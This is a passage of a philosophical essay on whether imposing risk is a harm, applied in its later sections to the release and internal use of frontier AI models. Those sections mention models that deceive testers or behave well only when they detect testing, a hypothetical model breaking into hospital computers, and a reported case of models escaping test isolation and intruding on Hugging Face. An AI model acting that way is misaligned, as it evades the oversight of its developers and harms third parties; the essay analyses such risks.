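Some accounts of risk harm can better explain why making toast doesn't harm a neighbour. For Oberdiek, it does her no harm because all her options remain acceptable, though he still has to say how much danger makes an option unacceptable. Placani's argument covers only risks aimed at harm, and a person making toast isn't trying to harm the neighbour. An account based on expected welfare has more difficulty, since even the smallest risk lowers expected welfare a little. Smith says in a note that treating risk as a harm would require him to restate the puzzles about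 a right against risk, but he doesn't think it would immediately solve them.

If imposing a risk isn't itself a harm, then limiting it requires a separate moral constraint, based on a right or on something else. Defenders of such a constraint don't have to treat a slight risk like a light pinch, so they can allow people to make toast without explaining why a small harm is permissible. But they still have to say which risks the constraint forbids. People who think risk is a harm may also need this constraint, to forbid games like Bill's with the fake gun, which harm nobody on Rowe's view.

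### A limit on probability

The simplest constraint would forbid risks above a certain probability. Smith supposes that the limit is one in 500,000, which allows making toast and forbids ordinary Russian roulette. But suppose Shooter puts one bullet in one of 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires it at Target's head. The risk is one in 600,000, which is within the limit, yet she does not seem entitled to do this.

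Small risks can also add up. Suppose that delivery drones fly over a woman's garden ten times a day, and that each flight has an independent one in a million chance of killing her. Every flight is within the limit. Over ten years there will be 36,500 flights, and the chance that one of them kills her is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)³⁶'⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.036,

or about one in 28. This is roughly 18,000 times the limit.

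If one company makes all the flights, we could apply the limit to the whole series, as we might with a company that releases one AI system after another. But if 36,500 neighbours each send one drone, none of them exceeds the limit. We could lower the limit until the total was acceptable, but to keep the woman's risk over ten years within one in 500,000, each flight would have to carry a risk below one in 18 billion. Smith puts the risk from making toast at around one in billions, so a limit that strict might well forbid making toast.

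Nozick sees that banning every act in such a series would be needlessly strict, because some of the flights could go ahead without much danger. Somebody has to decide which flights to allow. A government could do this by taxing each flight or issuing a fixed number of permits, but people without a government would have no obvious way to do either.

Applying a limit on probability also requires an estimate of the risk. Burri (2022) argues that principles about permissible risk shouldn't refer to quantified individual risks, partly because the available estimates are unlikely to fit the agent's situation. Felix's risk of a heart attack was 7% or 25%, depending on which group one put him in, so he would be under a 10% limit in one group and over it in the other.

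### Whether the harm would need a special explanation

Smith's solution keeps the limit but measures risk by how much explanation the harm would need if it happened. If making toast led to a neighbour's death, there must have been faulty wiring or a gas leak, and something must have kept the cook from putting out the fire. If Shooter killed Target with one of her 100,000 revolvers, we would need no such explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and that one was as normal a place for it as any other.

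To make this more exact, Smith ranks possible situations by how normal they are, with the most normal at zero. A harm's abnormality is the gap in rank between the most normal situation in which the act causes it and the most normal situation in which someone performs the act. The gap is zero for Target's death in roulette, however many revolvers there are, and large for the neighbour's death. Smith proposes that people have a right that others not act in ways that make harm to them insufficiently abnormal. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* he uses the same idea to say when a risk is small enough to ignore.

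On this measure, a group can't be at high risk while each member is at low risk. If there is a fairly normal situation in which a chemical in a river hurts somebody, then it hurts a particular person in that situation, and that person is also at high risk.

But the measure has some awkward results. Smith returns to McCarthy's example of the man who can dump his chemical in the pond or the river, and adds a high fence along the river and penalties for trespassing. Each of the million people downstream still has a one in a million chance of harm, but anyone harmed would have had to climb the fence, and that would need explaining. So dumping the chemical in the pond infringes the neighbour's right, while dumping it in the river may infringe nobody's, even though there is about a 63% chance that it will hurt someone.

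The drones raise the same problem. A crash would presumably need a special explanation, such as a failed rotor, so the flights are acceptable on Smith's measure. Ten million flights would also be acceptable, even though together they would almost certainly kill the woman. Smith suggests that people could also have a right against high probabilities of harm. This would cover one company that made ten million flights, but not ten million people who made one each.

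Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson argued in 2024 that risks "add up". In *Privileged Worlds, Additivity and Maximal Risk*, Smith (2026) replies that he can partly avoid their criticisms by reinterpreting his theory, especially its notion of maximal risk.

### Exchanging risks

Drivers endanger others, but most of them also gain from a system in which everyone may drive. Nozick reports a proposal by Charles Fried that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death, because each would gain the freedom to pursue his own ends. Similarly, Sven Ove Hansson thinks that everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the exposed person.

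This explains why driving differs from low-risk roulette, which gives Target nothing in return. It also handles accumulated risk better than a limit on each act does, because it depends on whether the woman under the drones benefits on balance from the whole arrangement. Quick deliveries do not compensate her for a one in 28 chance of death.

The main difficulty is that some people bear risks without sharing the benefits. Nozick mentions children who die in accidents before they are old enough to impose such risks on anyone. It doesn't help them much that every adult faced the same danger as a child. Jeb, the Amish farmer who never flies, is another example. He may gain indirectly from air travel, perhaps from medicine that arrives by plane, but if one counts every remote benefit, almost any risk will look like part of a fair exchange.

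Nozick thinks it would be fairer to pay people for each risk they bear, though calculating and making all those payments would be enormously expensive. Hansson's proposal avoids the payments, but somebody still has to judge whether the system is fair to people like Jeb. That judgement depends partly on whether being at risk harms him. If it does, he has been harmed for years, even if no debris ever lands on his farm.

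### Weighing risks against benefits

McCarthy holds that a sufficient benefit can justify infringing a right. On this view, making toast is permissible because the risk to the neighbour is so small. Smith objects that this trivialises rights. Someone can agree with McCarthy about the dying man and the drug and still deny that a wish for toast could ever justify infringing a right.

Weighing also has trouble with low-risk roulette. Suppose Shooter has a billion revolvers, so the risk to Target is one in six billion. A minute's excitement then outweighs the danger unless Target's life is worth more than six billion minutes (over 11,000 years) of excitement.

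McCarthy follows Thomson in appealing to intentions. Someone who plays Russian roulette on another person intends to impose a risk, whereas someone who makes toast only foresees one. Smith answers with a man whose toaster is broken. A third party offers to make him toast if he plays low-risk Russian roulette on a sleeping person, and he agrees. He has no wish to endanger anyone, but his act is hardly any better than if he did. Another man doesn't want toast and uses his toaster only to put his neighbour at some tiny risk. He is malicious, but the neighbour is not permitted to break his fingers to stop him.

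These cases count against the appeal to intentions. But Smith is also inclined to think that extreme force against Shooter could be warranted no matter how many revolvers she has, and that seems too strong. Thomson's driver imposes 600 times as much risk on a pedestrian as Shooter does with a billion revolvers, and nobody may break the driver's arm for it. When the risk is that small, the main objection to Shooter's game is her contempt for Target.

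### Fried's argument that constraints collapse

Barbara Fried thinks that people who believe in moral constraints have no real alternative to weighing the risks of useful activities against their benefits. She starts from the claim that imposing a risk and causing a harm are the same conduct, seen before and after the outcome. Before a quarry sets off a blast, for example, the blast hasn't hurt anyone. If only completed injuries count as harms, then no act is harmful when people have to decide whether to allow it, and if risks count too, almost every act is harmful. Either way, the concept of harm can't separate the acts we should allow from those we should forbid.

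Most theories therefore add that the agent must have been at fault, for example by failing to take reasonable care. But Barbara Fried finds that when philosophers explain what reasonable care is, they usually compare the likelihood and size of the harm with the value of the activity. Charles Fried, for instance, says that it is wrong to impose an *undue* risk, and decides what is undue by this kind of weighing. He adds that once people have done the weighing, it is absolutely wrong to go against the result. Barbara Fried comments that any supporter of cost-benefit analysis could accept a right of this kind.

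She also doubts that other familiar distinctions can help, such as those between intended and foreseen deaths and between known and unknown victims. When a government approves a vaccine or a bridge, it doesn't intend anyone to die, and it can often predict roughly how many people will die but not who. Since nearly all useful risky projects are alike in these respects, the distinctions can't help us decide which to approve. Suppose a vaccine against AIDS saves thousands of people in its first year and kills one. A court can order the company that makes it to compensate the victim's family, but if the court says the company had a duty not to injure anyone, it has to explain whether the company should stop selling the vaccine.

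If she is right that we can't use harm to tell permissible risks from impermissible ones, then settling whether risk is a harm won't help us decide which risks to allow. She says philosophers who try to explain how risky conduct can be wrong before it hurts anyone are trying to solve a problem that doesn't exist. But her argument doesn't show that Target wasn't harmed, and she sets aside reckless acts like Shooter's, which have no useful purpose to weigh against the risk.

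Her conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. She counts a rule as weighing even if it gives extra weight to badly off people, and she accepts that contractualism could justify departing from standard cost-benefit analysis. A rule that gave great weight to avoiding serious injury might therefore count as weighing in her sense and still forbid much of what that analysis would allow.

### Keating's priority for avoiding harm

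In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating defends rules of this kind against Fried. He points out that American law already uses two standards that are usually stricter than cost-benefit analysis. A *feasibility* standard requires people to reduce significant risks as far as they can without endangering the long-term health of the activity. A *safe-level* standard requires them to reduce risks until no significant risk of devastating injury remains.

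Suppose that fumes in a factory will probably kill ten of its workers. A ventilation system would cost $50 million and save six of them, and a second system would cost another $60 million and save three more. At $14.2 million per life, the benefits are

first system: 6 × $14.2 million = $85.2 million

second system: 3 × $14.2 million = $42.6 million.

Cost-benefit analysis recommends only the first system, which leaves four deaths. The feasibility standard also requires the second if the factory can pay for it and stay in business. If the remaining risk is significant, the safe-level standard requires removing that risk too, even if the factory has to close.

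Keating mainly argues that serious injuries take away powers people need whatever their aims are, while most benefits are useful only to people with particular aims. He also thinks that cost-benefit analysis treats a whole society like one person. A woman may reasonably accept a risk to her own health for higher pay, because she gets both the risk and the money. But when one person loses her health and others get the money, their gains don't make up for her loss. He doesn't object to simply weighing gains against losses when only property is at stake. For example, a captain may damage someone's dock to save his ship in a storm, as long as the ship's owner pays for the damage.

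This is a good reply to the claim that cost-benefit analysis is the only rational standard, and it doesn't require risk to be a harm. Keating can say that the factory must protect its workers because the fumes might destroy their lungs, without saying that a worker who stays healthy has lost anything.

But his standards still depend on which risks are "significant", so the problem of where to draw the line remains. They handle accumulated risks better, at least where a regulator can add the risks together. The American law on pesticides in food requires reasonable certainty that no harm will come from a person's *aggregate* exposure, from diet and all other sources, so a farmer can't defend his residue by pointing out that it would be harmless by itself.

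Giving priority to avoiding harm also helps less when there are serious harms on both sides. Fried cites a decision in the United Kingdom to check all the railway tracks after an accident. The disruption sent commuters onto the roads and probably caused many more deaths than the checks prevented. Keating explains why passengers' lives matter more than cheaper tickets, but the choice here was between passengers' deaths and other people's deaths on the road, and it is hard to see how to make that choice without comparing the numbers.

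## What each view implies for deploying AI systems

Shooter endangered only Target when she played Russian roulette. A company that releases an AI model could endanger everyone alive if the model might escape human control or help somebody build a weapon that kills billions. Suppose a company knows that its model has a one in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people, and releases it anyway because it expects the model to be useful. Nobody outside the company learns of the danger, and nothing goes wrong.

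The expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000.

This figure is easy to misread. Suppose a health agency gives everyone in the world a vaccine that kills one person in a million. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same as in the release. But the vaccine will almost certainly kill between 7,700 and 8,300 people, while the release will almost certainly kill nobody.

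### What the release does to the people it endangers

On the ex post view, the vaccine harms thousands of people and the release harms no one, though the company may still have acted badly by taking the risk.

At $10 million per statistical life, a one in a million risk of death costs each person $10, or $80 billion for the whole world. The $10 million value is typical of rich countries, and people in poor countries would pay far less to avoid the same risk. In terms of expected welfare, someone with forty years left to live loses a millionth of that time, or about 21 minutes.

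She gets the 21 minutes back once the danger has passed, as Target did, but that may take much longer. A model that anyone can download could stay in use for years, so a defender of risk harm can say that her loss lasted for years rather than a few seconds. It is still an odd sort of loss if she goes on to live all forty years.

On Oberdiek's account, it is hard to name an option that people lost. The danger is the same whether someone stays at home or moves to New Zealand, and a one in a million risk probably leaves both options acceptable. Lazar could say that everyone became slightly less secure, because everyone's survival depended a little on luck.

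Placani's main argument doesn't apply, since the company wasn't trying to hurt anyone. But by Lazar's reasoning about disrespect, a company that releases a model to gain benefits worth B values sparing an innocent person at no more than B/8,000. If it released the model for a profit of $8 billion, it treated each life as worth at most $1 million. If it also counted benefits to the public, for a total of $80 billion, the limit rises to $10 million, close to the figures American agencies use. That is much less disrespectful, provided the company estimated the benefits honestly.

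The views on which risk can wrong people without harming them also disagree about the release. For McCarthy, the company infringes 8 billion rights, each very slightly, and needs a benefit large enough to justify all the infringements together. A contractualist like Kumar compares individual objections instead of adding them up. The strongest objection to the release is then one person's one in a million chance of death. If the model would help researchers cure a fatal disease, a patient with that disease has a far stronger objection to withholding it. So a contractualist might allow the release even if it would be expected to kill more people than it saved. This is worrying when the danger is that everyone will die. Each person's objection would still be fairly weak even if it included losing their family and everything they had worked for, because the chance of that is also one in a million.

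On Smith's view, whether a release infringes anyone's right depends partly on where the danger comes from. If the model could kill everyone only through a freak combination of hardware faults and sabotage, the catastrophe would need a lot of explanation, and the release may infringe nobody's right. If the model is known to deceive its testers, a catastrophe might need no special explanation, however improbable it was. The release might then infringe people's rights, like roulette with a very large number of revolvers.

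### Expected harm in an AI system's decisions

Engineers who want AI systems to avoid harming people need a definition of harm that a system can apply before it acts. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) bases such a definition on the comparative account.

They begin with a disease that kills half the people who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The survival rates are the same:

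treatment 1: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

treatment 2: 0.8.

If treatments 1 and 2 have the same survival rate, a system that compares only survival rates ranks them equally. Doctors prefer treatment 1, because treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered without it.

To capture this difference, Richens and colleagues choose a *default action*, in this case giving no treatment, and use a causal model to estimate how the patient would have fared under it. The harm is

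max(0, utility under the default − actual utility),

averaged over the ways the default might have turned out. Taking the maximum with zero keeps benefits to some patients from cancelling out harms to others. To find the *expected* harm before acting, the system also averages over the possible results of its own action. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have lived, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

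This approach treats risk as a forecast of harm. A patient who takes treatment 2 and recovers had an expected harm of 0.1 beforehand but suffered no harm. Similarly, if the default is not releasing the model, releasing it has an expected harm of 8,000 deaths, but the actual harm is zero if the danger passes. An engineer can therefore build a system that accounts for risk without believing that risk is itself a harm.

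The system can also give harm extra weight by subtracting λ times the expected harm from the expected utility. With λ = 9, releasing the model would be worthwhile only if it were expected to save more than 10 × 8,000 = 80,000 lives.

The expected harm of an action depends on the default it is compared with, as another of their examples shows. Alice has invested $80, and her return is normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. If the default is to leave the investment alone, the trade has no expected harm, because it always leaves her with $10 more. Multiplying the investment by 20 has an expected harm of about $158, because it would multiply any losses too. Cancelling has an expected harm of about $51, because the investment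 would often have returned more than $80.

A company could exploit this. Suppose a rival will release a similar model if the company doesn't, and any flaw that would make one model kill everyone would make the other do so too. If the default is whatever would have happened otherwise, the company's release has no expected harm. The rival could say the same about its own release, so neither would count as harmful, even if everybody died. A default on which neither company releases a model avoids this result, but someone has to justify choosing it.

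Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, criticise the definition for its choice of default and for counting something as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. They also want to compare all available treatments at once, instead of comparing each one separately with doing nothing. On their analysis, treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%, so they still prefer treatment 1, but by a much smaller margin.

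They also doubt that we should just add up expected harms across people. A policy that is certain to harm one particular person has the same total as one that gives each of a thousand people a one in a thousand chance of that harm, but many people find it worse to single someone out. They discuss a proposal to weight each probability before adding, based on how people actually react to risk. However, those reactions are a poor guide to a risk this small, because people sometimes ignore tiny probabilities and sometimes exaggerate them. If the weighting reduces one in a million to zero, the release has no expected harm, and if it raises it to one in 100,000, the total is 80,000 expected deaths.

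### Making companies pay for catastrophic risks

Ordinary damages would give the company no reason to worry about the risk that its model kills everyone. No one would survive to sue if that happened, and if nothing happens, nobody can sue for negligence, because negligence requires damage.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial solution. He calls a risk *uninsurable* if the damages would be too large for anyone to pay, or if the catastrophe would leave no working courts. When an AI system causes a smaller injury in a way that shows it could have caused such a catastrophe, he thinks the court should also award punitive damages for the larger risk, even if the company was neither malicious nor reckless.

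Suppose there was a one in ten chance that the model would break into a hospital's computers to get more processing power, and it does. For the company to have faced an expected bill of $80 billion, the punitive award would have to be

$80 billion ÷ 1/10 = $800 billion.

Few companies could pay that. Weil also suggests compulsory insurance, but insurers would struggle to pay it too. The method is more practical for smaller risks. If the chance of killing everyone were one in a billion, the award would be $800 million.

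Like the risk-based damages that Adar and Perry suggest, this award is meant to deter companies, not to compensate for a loss, so it doesn't require risk to be a harm. But the company would pay nothing unless somebody was injured.

### The taxi driver and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) asks readers to imagine being in a taxi with their two closest relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver asks whether to jump the gap. Any sensible passenger would refuse, because the jump would save only five minutes and carry a 1% chance of a crash that would kill everyone in the car.

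Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. He sees three differences: nobody has a reliable estimate of the danger from a new model, the stakes are far greater, and the driver at least asked his passengers. He thinks all three make Altman's duty to hold back stronger than the driver's. The difference in stakes is more debatable than the others, because a useful model could do far more good than saving five minutes. Häggström admits this but thinks the possible loss grows by much more than the possible benefit.

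OpenAI released GPT-5, and no such catastrophe followed. But Häggström objects to taking the risk, whatever the outcome. He compares AI companies with the physicists who tested the first nuclear bomb in 1945. They thought it very unlikely that the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere, but their report recommended further work on the question, and the test went ahead anyway. We now know that such a fire was impossible. In the terms used for Shooter's gun, the test carried an evidence-relative risk even though its objective risk was zero, like the risk from a blank.

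Häggström doesn't demand complete safety. A chance of 1 in 10³⁰ of ending civilization wouldn't bother him, since he probably runs a greater one whenever he crosses a street. At a chance of one in a million, he calculates 8,000 expected deaths. He thinks this figure deserves very serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to well-known puzzles, such as Pascal's wager. Counting the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in the future raises the expected loss to 10 billion lives. He considers this step unnecessary, since the people alive now are reason enough for caution.

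The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each of us has a *Faust parameter*, the highest probability of human extinction we would accept in return for the benefits of advanced AI. He put his own at 2%. Häggström won't name a figure, but says his is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He accepts that people can dispute this estimate, and thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

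He also warns against applying a Faust parameter to each release separately. If every release has an independent 2% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ, which gives

after 10 releases: 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

after 34 releases: 0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.503

after 35 releases: 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.493.

If each release carried a 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. To keep the total risk from all 35 at 2%, each release could carry a risk of at most about one in 1,700.

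The total risk depends heavily on the assumption that each model's risk is independent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the industry's methods are fatally flawed, in which case the first powerful model will kill everyone, and otherwise all the models are safe. The total risk then stays at 2% however many models companies release. But if each model is more capable than the last, later releases may be more dangerous, and the total risk could grow faster than calculated. In either case, Aaronson's 2% was for AI development as a whole, so a company that used all of it on one model would leave none for its competitors or its own next model.

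### What delay would cost

Aaronson accepts as much as 2% because humanity faces other dangers, and he hopes AI will reduce them. For instance, suppose that wars and pandemics have a 10% chance of wiping everyone out without advanced AI, and a 5% chance with it. If AI itself adds a 2% risk, the chance of survival is

0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.93

with AI and 0.90 without it. But if AI reduces the other dangers only from 10% to 9%, the chance of survival with AI is 0.98 × 0.91 ≈ 0.89, and building it makes extinction more likely.

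Waiting can also lead to deaths. Suppose the model would save a million people a year by speeding up medical research, so that a month's delay would result in about 83,000 deaths. If another month of safety work would reduce the risk of killing everyone from one in a million to one in ten million, it would save 7,200 lives in expectation, and on these figures the company should release the model now. If the month would reduce the risk from 2% to 0.2%, it would save 144 million lives in expectation, and the company should wait. Someone who believes in constraints could give more weight to the people the model might kill than to those who would die because of the delay, but in the second case the company should wait even without that extra weight. Much of the disagreement about slowing down AI is therefore about how large the danger is, which views about harm don't settle.

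Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a set probability of disaster. He thinks that good choices can make the risk very small, and that well-built AI will be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. He opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but wants laws that require risk assessments and slow the most dangerous work. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

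Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint is fair, because careful work could reduce the risk without reducing it enough. But if Amodei is right that developers can control the danger, the company in the stipulated case is harder to excuse. It could no longer defend itself just by saying that the risk was only one in a million, because people could ask why it hadn't made the risk smaller.

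### Asking 8 billion people

No company can ask everyone on Earth for consent the way the taxi driver could ask his passengers. Green (2023) observes in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?* that people who buy self-driving cars sign consent forms, but the pedestrians those cars might hit do not. Since nobody could send a detailed form to every citizen, he suggests that the public debate such technologies and that elected officials look after people's interests.

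A strict requirement of individual consent would be unworkable. Häggström reports Hansson's argument that informed consent, as doctors understand it, includes a right to opt out. If everyone affected by a large project could veto it, hardly any would go ahead, and most of the technology that has made people richer would never have existed. Hansson thinks that consent without a veto shouldn't be called informed consent. Häggström concludes that AI companies need collective consent instead, from elections in which AI is a central issue and voters understand it.

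Collective consent would answer much of the complaint about unchecked power that Maheshwari and Nyholm describe. Karpf (2026) raises the same complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, where he asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. But voters in the United States can't consent on behalf of people in Kenya, who would die in the same catastrophe. Being outvoted also doesn't reduce anyone's risk. If being at risk is itself a harm, the minority is still harmed, even though an election can make it legitimate to impose that harm on them.

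### When nobody agrees on the probability

The stipulated case is unrealistic because the company knows the probability. According to Häggström, Amodei said in 2023 that the risk of catastrophe was between 10% and 25%. If catastrophe meant everyone's death, a 25% risk would imply 2 billion expected deaths. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) write in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that most experts who warn about extinction claim only that the risk is unclear and we can't dismiss it, not that it is highly probable.

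Past frequencies are little help in estimating the risk that releasing a model will kill everyone. No release has done so, but earlier models were weaker, and if one had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it. The objective risk may not be a useful notion here either. Once a company finishes training a model, whether the model would turn against people in a given situation might already be settled, just as the position of Shooter's bullet was settled once the cylinder stopped. But researchers can't yet look inside a model and reliably see what it would do.

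Without a probability, we can't calculate a fall in expected welfare or a price for the risk. McCarthy can't say how great a benefit would justify the risk, and people can't tell whether it exceeds their Faust parameter. On the ex post view, we can still judge afterwards whether anyone was harmed, but someone deciding whether to release a model needs an answer before then.

Some of the other views don't require an exact estimate of the risk. A company can show disrespect for people by not bothering to find out how dangerous its model is. People can also object that the company has unchecked power over them, whatever the odds of harm. But this objection applies to a fairly safe model as well as a dangerous one, so a regulator can't use it to decide which models to allow.

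Burri wants principles that don't rely on such figures, and so would not see the missing one as a special problem for AI. Druzin and colleagues rely on the *precautionary principle*, which says that if an activity might do serious and irreversible damage, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for putting off preventive measures. They argue that this principle, together with the right to life, obliges states to regulate AI now. But people on both sides can appeal to precaution. Amodei could say that a pause might let an authoritarian state build AI first, which might also do irreversible damage.

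The feasibility standard that Keating defends seems more useful. A regulator applying it would have to judge that the risk was significant and know which precautions reduce it, but wouldn't need to know whether they reduce it from 10% to 5% or from 1% to 0.5%. The standard also fits Amodei's view that the danger depends on what developers do. It wouldn't satisfy Häggström, though, because a company might take every feasible precaution and still have an unacceptably dangerous model.

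He doubts that companies' current tests could show otherwise. Testers can try only some of the situations a model will encounter, and a clever model might behave well because it detects that it is being tested.

### Models that stay inside the company

Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (November 2026), based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models. People at both companies were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

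A model that is kept from customers can still do damage while the company's own staff use or test it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how some of its models got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, an AI company that nobody had told them to target. Hugging Face suffered an actual intrusion, so the tests did more than impose a risk on it.

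An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". OpenAI appears to agree. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November 2026, sets out separate precautions for research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company contains models in isolated environments. Once staff start using a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It admits that these documents will be hard to make as rigorous as those used in aviation or nuclear power.

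According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and used what it learned to design better tests. Such discoveries are a good reason to try a model on a small scale before releasing it, but outsiders still bear some of the risk of the trial.

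In some ways, outsiders have a stronger complaint about a model kept for internal use than they would about a public release. The company's employees know about the model and can resign, but most outsiders don't know it exists, so they can't press for rules about it or take precautions. This puts them closer to Target's position. They may also get less in return, because a company that keeps a model for its own research may give them nothing for years, while releasing an equally dangerous one would at least offer them something. That makes the risk harder to defend as part of the kind of fair system Hansson describes.
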